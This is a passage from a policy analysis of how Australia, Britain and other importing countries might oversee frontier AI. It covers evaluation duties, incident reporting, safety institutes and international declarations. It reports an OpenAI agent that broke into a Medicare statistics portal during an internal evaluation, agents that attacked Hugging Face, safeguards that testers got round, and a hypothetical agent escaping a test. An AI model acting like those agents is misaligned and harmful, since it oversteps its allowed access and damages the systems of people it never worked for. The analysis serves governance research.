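A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties". The Australian AI Safety Institute would handle evaluation, according to ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

If the Australian plan passes in this form, Australia would probably be the first country outside the EU with a firm duty on developers to have their models evaluated. Albanese called Australia "a first mover in this space", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), but EU law already contains similar duties. The Australian duties would go further than the EU's in one respect. They would apply to companies operating in the country and cover all stages of development, so they could reach a model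 that a company has not released.

Officials in Canberra could check compliance with some duties more easily than others. Anyone can read a published framework, and an evaluator with access to a model can test it from anywhere. But an official can't easily verify security controls inside a laboratory in San Francisco, and a duty to report incidents works only if the company notices the incident and admits it.

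Piper Alderman notes that the government's announcement gives no starting date and no threshold for which companies or models count as frontier AI. The announcement also doesn't mention protection for companies that report their own failures.

On the same day, the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. The review suggests a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Ordinary hacking law requires prosecutors to prove that someone at the company wanted its agent to break in, but this offence would not. Australia could still collect a fine only if the company had assets in the country or valued its business there enough to pay.

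### The committee's final report

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, in November. It makes 46 recommendations, none of which is law yet. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the report asks for a risk-based framework with penalties, deadlines for reporting incidents, independent evaluation and auditing, and more money for the AI Safety Institute. It also proposes licences for AI infrastructure such as large data centres.

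The committee proposes a rule to discourage companies from hiding their failures. Regulators could not punish a company on the basis of information that the law had forced it to disclose about possible unauthorised activity, but they could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This gives up some power to punish in return for information, which seems worthwhile when the evidence is on a foreign company's servers and Australian investigators have little chance of finding it alone.

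Several recommendations depend on where training happens. Australian agencies would get early access to frontier models trained in Australia. Companies that train there would have to account for their training data and, where the rights holders are easy to identify, negotiate payment with them. A company that trains in Texas could use the same Australian songs without these obligations. Training in Australia would give the government more control over a developer, but the copyright rules would give the developer a reason to train elsewhere. The committee still wants creators to be paid, and Senator Pocock's dissenting report goes further, asking that companies be required to seek permission first.

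### Evaluation through other countries' institutes

The committee wants evaluators to work inside frontier laboratories with "employee-like access" to their systems and activities. Australia can require this of laboratories on its own territory, but almost all frontier training happens abroad. According to Piper Alderman, the committee suggests that a laboratory could satisfy Australia for models trained abroad by working with overseas AI safety institutes, presumably through the Network that links them.

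The law firm's summary gives no detailed procedure, but a company in California might, for example, admit evaluators from the American or British institute, who would examine its model and safety practices and send their findings to Canberra. The Australian regulator would then decide whether the company had met its duty. The company would avoid a separate inspection by every country where it sells the model, and Australia would not need its own staff in California.

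Australia's law would then depend on institutes that Australia does not control. If a developer refused the British institute's evaluators, as Anthropic recently did with a major model, the institute could not compel it to cooperate. Australia could punish the refusal only through its own market, by fining the developer or keeping the model out.

The American government could also stop the arrangement. Another order like the one in June would end access for a British or Australian evaluator inside the laboratory, along with every other foreign national. American evaluators could continue, but the government could decide what they may share.

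The proposal would still improve on either method alone. The institutes have expertise and, in some cases, good relations with the developers, but they cannot impose penalties. Australia could impose them, though it could not inspect the laboratory. A developer that now treats an invitation from the British institute as optional would have a commercial reason to accept it if Australian sales depended on the result. That reason would be stronger if Canada and Japan adopted the same condition.

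The Australian law would need to specify what happens when no partner institute can do the evaluation. The regulator could accept the company's own tests, but then the company would lose little by refusing outside evaluators. It could keep the model off the market, but then Australians couldn't use it. Or it could allow a limited release while its own institute tested the public version. The institute would learn something about the model, but very little about how the company trained it or what else the company was running internally.

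## Whether a government can learn what it needs on its own

Every approach in this debate depends on information. Australia can't enforce a standard for evaluating models without knowing how a model behaves, and its hospitals can't prepare for a new hacking tool that nobody has told them about. Supporters of international cooperation argue that foreign companies and governments hold too much of this information for an importing country to manage alone. They are mostly right about incidents and unreleased models, but a government can learn a lot about a released model without anyone's permission.

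### What a government needs to know

A government needs to know what models can do, how well their safeguards work, what has gone wrong with them and which ones are coming next, and the developer nearly always knows these things first.

| What the government needs to know | Who else may know | What it can do alone | What it needs others for |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a released model can do | Anyone who tests it | Buy access or download the weights, then test | Tests of a closed model without its filters |
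| What an unreleased model can do | Institutes the developer admits | Almost nothing | Access to the model, or an institute's findings |
| How well the safeguards work | Outside testers, after release | Try to get round them | Their design and record of failures |
| What has gone wrong | Sometimes the victim | Monitor its own systems | Reports from the company or another government |
| What is coming, and when | Sometimes the US government | Read announcements | Advance notice |

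To test a released model, a government needs an account, some computing time and competent staff. Testing can produce results quickly. Amazon's researchers got round some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days of its general release, and an Australian team with the same skills could have tried too. With an open-weight model, testers can also remove the safeguards and see how it behaves without them. A closed model is harder to judge, because when it refuses a request, an outsider often can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter stopped it.

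The design of the test also matters. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, wants evaluations of AI agents to examine the steps an agent takes as well as whether it completes its task, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. If a test checked only the final answer, an agent could pass by breaking into a server to find it.

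Australia's AI Safety Institute has a total budget of A$30 million over four years, or A$7.5 million a year. Its British counterpart gets about A$120 million a year, sixteen times as much. The American centre gets about US$10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). But the US government has legal power over the developers, so it can get information that Britain has to ask for.

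When public testing isn't enough, a government can ask the developer for access, require it by law or rely on another government. The EU can now compel access, and Australia's planned law would allow it too. Most other importing countries have to depend on the goodwill of a company or an ally.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an AI agent at OpenAI was looking up public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. Researchers use the portal to look up aggregate figures, and it contains no individual medical or financial records. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

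In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below come mainly from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Services Australia is the agency responsible for Medicare.

| Event | Australian date in 2026 | Time since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, about 4–5 am | |
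| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 10 September, 2.42 am | At least 29 days |
| Services Australia notices the email | 11 September, 2.12 pm | 35.5 hours |
| Its staff confirm the weakness in the portal | 15 September | 4 days |
| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 19 September | 4 days |

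The email came 83 days after the breach, and the Prime Minister's office learned of it after 92 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (2026) gives 84 days because it uses the American date of the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date of the email.

OpenAI found the incident while reviewing billions of agent runs. It had started looking for misbehaviour after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in July. The company attributed the delay in notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, during that delay, but Altman did not mention the breach. Jason Kwon of OpenAI later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman had not known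 about it, although others at the company had. A minister can therefore have access to a company's most senior people and still not hear about an incident in his own country.

OpenAI also decided what to tell the public. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour (behaviour its developers did not intend) and six reports, none of which covered the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts incidents affecting outsiders on a "Slow Track". Government staff worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready.

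The first public account was also rather too reassuring. Marles said the agent's contact with three other Australian websites appeared entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. According to the later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to the Medicare portal.

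### What a duty to report would have changed

At a hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that the law let them decide whether to tell the authorities about such breaches (*OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*, The Straits Times). Kwon said that in responding to the incidents, OpenAI was "trying to come up with a standard to apply". David Masters, Anthropic's head of policy for Australia and New Zealand, said his company, like OpenAI, was open to mandatory disclosure. Anthropic also told the inquiry that a long investigation had found no breaches of Australian government systems by its own agents. This may well be true, but Canberra cannot check it independently.

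Walayat Hussain, who directs an AI laboratory at the Australian Catholic University, proposes that companies notify the government within 72 hours when their models enter its systems without permission. If the 72 hours had started when OpenAI recorded the incident, the notice would have been due by 15 August, 26 days before the actual email. But the rule would not have shortened the longest delay, the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To shorten that, a law would also need to make developers monitor their agents closely. Hussain's proposal would partly do this by requiring companies to keep logs of what an agent accessed and produce an audit trail on request.

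Services Australia could have noticed the breach itself, since the agent entered its server, but nothing in the timeline suggests that the agency knew before OpenAI's email. The weakness was still there when staff confirmed it on 15 September, so another intruder could have used it at any time in the 88 days after the breach. The portal was an old system, and the minister responsible has asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site.

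The nine-day delay after the email was also a domestic failure. The agency checked the inbox, which often received hoaxes, only once a day. A weekend then passed before staff began to validate the report. They told the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, but the Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute heard nothing for another four days. OpenAI made this worse by writing to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which Albanese called unacceptable. But Australia had no dedicated contact for AI companies, and Hussain recommends setting one up.

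With a 72-hour deadline and a contact who told the Prime Minister's office the same day, the office would have known after 57 days instead of 92. OpenAI's monitoring and Australia's own defences would account for almost all of those 57 days.

A government can make some improvements without a foreign company's consent. Hussain wants the government to attack its own systems regularly with AI agents and human experts, since last year's test is a poor guide to this year's agents. Britain has run two pilot schemes that used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses across government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Such programmes still need a good model, but they can go ahead even if a developer won't admit a mistake.

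Britain is also considering a duty to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warns that the duty might apply only to victims, such as operators of essential services, and not to AI companies. A duty limited to victims would have achieved very little in the Medicare case, because the victim learned of the breach from the AI company.

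The United States has no general system that requires companies to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The draft Great American AI Act, a bipartisan proposal from June 2026, would require large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the US government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require major incidents to be reported to the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). That bill would also require registered outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.

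Either bill would help Australia only if American officials passed the reports on, and those officials might never receive a report like the one about Medicare. Marles called the breach's impact "relatively minor", and a company could reasonably decide that the breach was neither critical nor major. An Australian reporting duty could cover any unauthorised entry into a government system, however little damage it did.

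### Britain's access to unreleased models

Among governments without direct power over the main American developers, Britain's seems to know the most about their models. Its AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that in August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said no other country outside the United States had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. His claim doesn't cover Chinese models, which British testers can download only after release, if the developer publishes the weights.

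The institute's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed the value of this access. British evaluators could confirm for themselves that the unreleased model was able to exploit security weaknesses, while most governments had to rely on Anthropic's account of what it could do. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said afterwards that many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. She planned to work with middle powers such as France, Germany and Canada, and to publish best practice on evaluating models at a meeting of the national institutes in July.

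Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-release evaluations. They also note that it has attracted excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies.

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill might assess it too leniently, though the public record gives some evidence against this. The institute reported what Mythos could do, and a member of the House of Lords said in June that the institute had found ways round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. But outsiders can't tell what the institute has found and not made public.

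The institute's access is also less secure than Narayan's claim suggests. As Mondaq reported, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for testing before release. The US government can also interrupt access. On 12 October, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences 'likely, if not inevitable', minister warns* called this a reversal, after lobbying by Narayan, of a White House ban on British access to the newest American models. The terms of the ban are unclear, and other outlets described the change more cautiously. ITPro wrote that the institute had "once again" received models before release, while Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) said that the tests followed work with developers and the US government. These accounts suggest that Britain temporarily lost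 early access and needed the US government's cooperation to regain it.

The next day, a House of Commons committee questioned the officials responsible. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said it does not certify models or approve their release, and can't stop a company from releasing a model it considers dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026) describes their evidence.

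The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) also lists four developers as witnesses, and they disagreed about the need for a law. Anthropic's representative said rules should be mandatory. OpenAI's representative wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting. The witness from Google DeepMind, the only one of the four developers headquartered in London, did not endorse a mandatory legal framework and said the company's priority was to work on standards. Meta's representative pointed to Britain's existing sector regulators.

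In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that voluntary cooperation has made the institute's work possible. But the committee also found that companies can still release a model without showing it to the institute first, keep an incident to themselves, and go ahead when the institute's assessment is worse than their own. Anthropic did not show the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it. A company could easily keep an incident from Britain, as happened in Australia, and de Zoete's evidence confirms that the institute could not stop a company from going ahead despite a worse assessment.

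The committee therefore wants legal powers of access to models and mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses. It would give the enforcement powers to a new regulator and leave the institute as a source of technical evidence, as the Society for Computers & Law explains. With the roles separated, a company's engineers may speak more freely to scientists who want to understand a model than to officials who can ban it. This advantage would shrink if the scientists passed everything to the regulator, so a law would need to specify what they must hand over.

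Legal powers would also make it harder for a company that sells in Britain to refuse the evaluators, but they wouldn't help against another White House ban.

### How governments share what they know

Most governments will never have an institute like Britain's, so they have to learn from the few that do. In May 2024 ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent in Seoul to create an international network of AI safety institutes. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, hoped at the time that members would share findings, datasets and expertise. The network first met in San Francisco that November, with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States as founding members.

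The Network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name, and so has its American member. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The United States initially chaired the Network, but its current role is uncertain. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails on AI, and in June 2026 Congress had still not formally authorised the American centre. The House draft would do so and provide up to US$100 million a year, ten times the centre's current budget. Until Congress authorises the centre, other members would be unwise to rely on it.

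The Network's most practical work is joint testing. Australia's AI Safety Institute says the country has taken part in exercises to improve how countries test general models, check how AI works in different languages, and assess the risk that AI agents will leak data, commit fraud or threaten computer security. In the first exercise, members tested a version of Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, so nobody needed special access.

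Joint testing exercises help because institutes can otherwise get different results from the same model just by testing it differently. In 2024 the Atlantic Council found no agreement even on the difference between a "frontier" and an "advanced" model, or on what counts as adversarial testing of AI. If Singapore and Australia test models the same way, Australia can rely on Singapore's results and spend its small budget on something else. But the institutes learn nothing about unreleased models by jointly testing public ones.

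Australia's memorandum with Britain could in principle go further, because the British institute has access to unreleased models. The official summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), is dated 25 May, when Australia was still setting up its own institute. It lists information sharing and joint research as aims but gives no deadlines, and it mentions no commitment by either country to warn the other about incidents.

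The Medicare breach came 25 days later. Britain could have warned Australia only if OpenAI had told Britain first, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have known about the breach until August.

The *International AI Safety Report*, for which more than 30 countries nominated an advisory panel, has a wider audience. Even a government with no institute can use it to learn what researchers know about a risk and how strong the evidence is. But the report mostly reviews published research, and the full version appears about once a year. The 2026 edition came out in February, two months before Anthropic gave its first partners access to Mythos Preview, so a government that relied on it would have had no warning of that model.

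On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered to open the "capabilities and expertise" of the AI Security Institute to other countries, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. This could help a small country more than another round of joint tests. If Kenya could send a model to British evaluators, or have them train Kenyan staff, it would avoid much of the cost of building its own laboratory. But Britain can't promise to share what companies have shown it in confidence, and Kenya would have to trust Britain to examine the risks that matter most to Kenyans.

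### Trade secrets, classified findings and the fear of liability

A developer that lets British evaluators examine an unreleased model has good reasons to limit what they pass on. The results may reveal the model's planned release date or which training methods worked, and each additional government that holds them could leak them. If Britain shared too freely, the developer could stop inviting its evaluators.

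The developer and the institute could settle much of this before a test begins by agreeing which foreign institutes will receive the results and in how much detail. Christoph's standard summary would suit this purpose, since it wouldn't have to reveal how the company built the model.

Some findings are secret for national security reasons. A precise account of how a model helps someone attack a power grid, for example, would help attackers as well as defenders. Australia's institute works with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, and Britain's works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of British intelligence. Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States have shared intelligence for decades through Five Eyes. Japan, Kenya and Singapore are members of the Network but not of Five Eyes, so they may get much less of this information.

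Institutes could share a warning without revealing the method behind it. An electricity company in Nairobi needs to know which software to repair, but not which prompts made a model dangerous. Security researchers often work this way already. They tell the maintainers about a flaw privately and publish the details only after most users have had time to install the repair.

Fear of liability is harder to deal with, because a company that reports an incident may be supplying evidence against itself. Within two weeks of OpenAI's email, the Australian government had set up a taskforce that would consider whether the company had committed an offence. That was a reasonable response to a break-in, but it may discourage other developers from reporting incidents.

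Suppose reporting an incident would cost a company L in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If the company stays silent, the incident comes out anyway with probability q, and the company then pays L plus a penalty S for hiding it. A company that considers only cost will report if L < q(L + S). With invented figures of 20 for L and 10% for q, S has to be more than 180. When the evidence is on servers in another country, q will usually be low, so an importing country would need a very high penalty and a way to collect it.

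Better protection for whistleblowers would raise q. If q rose to 25%, a penalty above 60 would be enough. The government could also reduce what a company loses by reporting if it limited how its agencies may use the report. If a company that reports loses only 5, while one that is caught hiding an incident still loses 20 plus the penalty, a penalty above 30 is enough even with q at 10%.

This second approach is known as limited-use protection. The Australian parliamentary committee's proposal on compulsory disclosures is a version of it. Australia's Cyber Security Act 2024 already contains a narrower rule for cyber incidents. When a company voluntarily gives information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator, agencies can use it to respond to an incident, but generally not to bring a civil or regulatory case against that company. Parliament designed the rule for victims of attacks, so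 a developer whose own agent caused the breach would probably need new protection.

American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator usually does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and AI law would need similar exceptions. Otherwise a company could escape punishment for recklessness by reporting it quickly.

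Limited-use protection also has to work across borders. An Australian promise would not bind a prosecutor or a court in California, so OpenAI could still fear that a candid report to Canberra would end up in an American lawsuit. It might also fear that Australia would forward the report to a British or European regulator that isn't bound by the same limits. Australia can write the protection into its own law, but any government it shares reports with would have to agree to respect it.

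## Whether cooperation works without the United States and China

In the autumn of 2026, governments that mostly import frontier AI twice agreed on a common position without the United States or China. So far they have relied on persuasion. Pressure might get them further, depending on how much their markets are worth to the developers and how the US government would respond.

### Two declarations

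Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States and China were not on the list, nor were Britain, France, Japan and India, as The Jakarta Post noted. The list seems to have grown since. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries the next day, and by the end of October LaForge and Orr put the number of leaders at more than 30, according to PYMNTS.

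The leaders want companies to test frontier models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. They also want UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. But they did not say where the threshold should be or who would do the testing. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that governments would still have to negotiate all of this. The leaders called for "mandatory" testing without committing to pass any law. Albanese, one of the signatories, announced binding duties seven weeks later, though the Medicare breach had given him a separate reason to act.

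The French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Declaration on 9 November. About 50 people took part, many by video, and this time companies signed as well as governments. The Dutch and Canadian governments have given different lists of signatories. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies. The Canadian list, as reported in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), omits Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and adds a tenth company, Sakana AI of Tokyo.

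Japan's chief cabinet secretary said his government decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach yet, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. Leaders of all three countries whose signatures are disputed took part in the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch list probably mixes participants with signatories. The safer count of signatories is six governments and ten companies.

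All of those six governments except France had already signed the Call. Germany, Australia, Singapore and the European Commission are on neither Paris list. The progress between September and November was therefore among companies rather than governments.

| | Call for Control | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 countries and the European Commission at first, more later | Probably six |
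| Companies | None | Probably ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft |
| What companies should do | Test before release and admit independent evaluators | Disclose capabilities and known risks, support outside evaluation where appropriate, be able to shut models down |
| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share incident reports, explore a UN institution | Protect whistleblowers, clarify liability, help build common tests |
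| Verification | A possible future institution | National authorities and outside evaluators, with no common inspector |
| Consequence of a breach | None | None |

The companies kept a good deal of discretion. They promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with their existing practices, so Anthropic could probably withhold another model from the British institute without breaking that promise. The promise to be able to shut a model down is firmer, and it covers training and internal use, which a condition of sale can't easily cover. But the company decides when to use the shutdown mechanism. The mechanism would have done little about the agent that entered the Medicare portal, because OpenAI may have taken up to 54 days to notice.

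The signatories recognise the value of sharing information about incidents quickly and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, but they set no deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, notes that they also did not agree on shared limits to risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks effective means of enforcement.

Macron's office described the declaration as the first to bring together company commitments to a coordinated international response to the risks of advanced models. That description seems to conflict with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Those companies promised to define intolerable levels of risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its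 risks below those levels. The Paris signatories promised nothing as definite, and fewer frontier developers took part.

Small countries may get more from the text's less prominent provisions on publishing evaluations and recognising standards. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which comes close to Christoph's proposal for a standard summary. A regulator in Nairobi could use the repository without negotiating with anyone. The signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that competent national authorities establish "or recognize". A country with no laboratory could perhaps recognise a British or European standard and hold a company to it, although the text doesn't specify which country's authority counts when a model is built in one country and sold in another.

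### When companies sign and their governments do not

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the US government has not signed. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris meeting, so the government presumably knew what the companies were promising and allowed it. This is some progress for importing countries, which obtained a commitment about work done in San Francisco without a treaty or the US government's signature.

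Another order like the one in June would override whatever Anthropic signed in Paris. A company can also abandon a declaration more easily than a state can leave a treaty, since no parliament has to vote on the withdrawal. An American regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceiving customers, but enforcement would then still depend on the United States.

Importing governments could strengthen developers' promises by writing them into contracts. A Canadian ministry, for example, could buy only from developers that give an independent evaluator access, and stop paying if they withdrew it. A Canadian court could enforce those terms, but the amounts would be small compared with a developer's total sales.

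Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is on the published lists. Six of the ten companies that did sign (Mistral, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia) are based in importing countries, whose governments already have legal power over them. The declaration therefore matters mostly for the promises it adds from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Someone who wants help with an attack can still use a model from a developer that did not sign. If the governments later try to turn the promises into strict duties, the signatories can fairly complain that Google would not have to meet them.

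### What the home countries are doing

Google and Meta signed the voluntary White House accord, along with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, according to NDTV Profit. The accord therefore covers more of the leading American AI developers than the Paris Declaration does.

If one of the promised outside auditors finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, importing countries benefit too, because they use the same model. But the published accounts of the accord include no right for foreign governments to read the audits or influence what the auditors look for. Auditors who concentrate on threats to American security may never learn that a model gives dangerous medical advice in Swahili. Importing governments could ask for the audit reports as a condition of sale. This would cost the developer less than most other conditions, since it will already have paid for the audit.

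Axios reported that the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue after their presidents met in late September. If an American company's agent escaped from a test and disrupted a Chinese power grid, a quick explanation could keep Beijing from mistaking this for an attack. Other countries that would suffer from a conflict between the two would benefit without taking part in the talks. However, they would not necessarily hear about the agent, even if it had also entered their own power grids.

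In a column for Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, a deputy director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argues that the dialogue reduces miscalculation and gives other countries a stable setting in which to cooperate. The author says regional organisations could then raise their members' concerns, but names no procedure for this. The author also warns that very strict regional rules could become market barriers, and urges regions to stay open to foreign companies that comply. The column is one researcher's opinion rather than Chinese policy, but it suggests that a coalition that closed its market might draw complaints from Beijing as well as Washington.

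The United States and China could also agree on something that other countries dislike, such as keeping the most capable models to themselves, and those countries would have little power to stop them.

The United States is also building international support for its own position. Nearly three dozen countries have signed a declaration on AI regulatory policy under Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*. Norway, which co-launched the Call, has also joined Pax Silica. In the Norwegian Government's *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, its trade minister cites economic security and the chance to create value with the other members. A country can consistently want both, but membership in Pax Silica gives it more to lose if it joins a coalition that the United States opposes.

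### What a shared market could demand

LaForge and Orr want India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to make testing and audits a condition of access to their combined market. These countries would also pool money for safety research, share testing facilities and agree on red lines before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

Of the five countries outside Europe, only South Africa was among the first signatories of the Call. Most of the governments that would give the coalition much of its buying power have therefore not shown an interest in joining. Within Europe, the EU has one set of rules for GPAI models, which only the Commission enforces, so Finland or France could not easily add a condition of its own, and the coalition would have to persuade the EU.

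*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) offers a reason why capable countries might prefer not to commit. Tran studies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which delay and hedge, side with a great power on selected matters, and mediate between rival sets of rules. Tran argues that authority passes to the institutions that certify, audit and demand disclosure because nobody can fully explain how a frontier model reaches its answers. Drug regulation developed similarly, through trials and monitoring for medicines whose workings scientists only partly understood. A country that becomes good at auditing could gain influence over AI without closing its market to anyone, though Tran does not claim that a country's position automatically gives it leverage. Japan is not one of the cases, but its reason for not signing in Paris fits the description of hedging quite well.

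Whether a developer accepts a condition on market access depends on whether complying would cost it less than leaving the market. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule costs a developer 5. A coalition has one large member, whose market is worth 13 to the developer, and six small members worth 2 each, for a total of 25. The developer will leave a small member that sets the rule alone, because it would rather lose 2 than pay 5. If all seven set the rule, the developer complies, because leaving would cost it 25.

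| Situation (invented figures) | Cost of complying | Loss from leaving | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small country alone | 5 | 2 | Leaves |
| All seven countries | 5 | 25 | Complies |
| One small member defects | 5 | 23 | Complies |
| The same, but 80% of sales continue through the defector | 5 | 4.6 | Leaves |
| The large member defects | 5 | 12 | Complies |
| The large member and four small ones defect | 5 | 4 | Leaves |
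| All seven hold, but Washington penalises compliance by 22 | 27 | 25 | Leaves |

A coalition of this size could lose its largest member and three small ones and still be worth 6 to the developer. A single defector matters much more if businesses in the other countries can buy the model through a subsidiary there. To prevent this, members would have to regulate the model's use at home as well as its sale, which is at least within their power.

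Every member is also tempted to defect, because it may still get the safer model and stay on good terms with Washington if the others hold firm.

The United States could retaliate by putting pressure on the coalition's members or on the developer. If new tariffs would cost a small country three times what the rule is worth to it each year, that country will probably drop the rule, much as Canada dropped its digital services tax. Washington would have to repeat this with most of the coalition, but it could start with the large member as a warning to the others. The coalition could respond by sharing the losses of whichever country Washington singles out. Since 2023, EU law has allowed joint countermeasures against economic pressure on member states.

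Penalising the developer might be easier for the US government. In the example, threatening to withdraw government contracts worth more than 20 would be enough to make the developer leave a market worth 25. If the US government forbade compliance, for example by barring foreign evaluators from American laboratories, no market would be big enough to make the developer comply.

The example also assumes that the developer believes the threat, although carrying it out would hurt the coalition's own hospitals and banks. Those hospitals and banks could replace some American models with Chinese ones. This makes the threat more believable, but it protects nobody if the Chinese developer hasn't done the testing either.

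This reasoning supports modest conditions. If the coalition's market is worth 25 to a developer, a rule that costs 5 to follow can survive some members defecting, while one that costs 24 would fail after the first small defection. Developers also have less reason to ask Washington for help over a required audit report than over a ban.

Conjecture, a London AI company, and the campaign group ControlAI want a coalition of middle powers to try to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans. *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, proposes that members restrict such work at home, verify one another's compliance and put trade pressure on countries that refuse. The pressure would grow with the membership until even the United States and China found it better to join.

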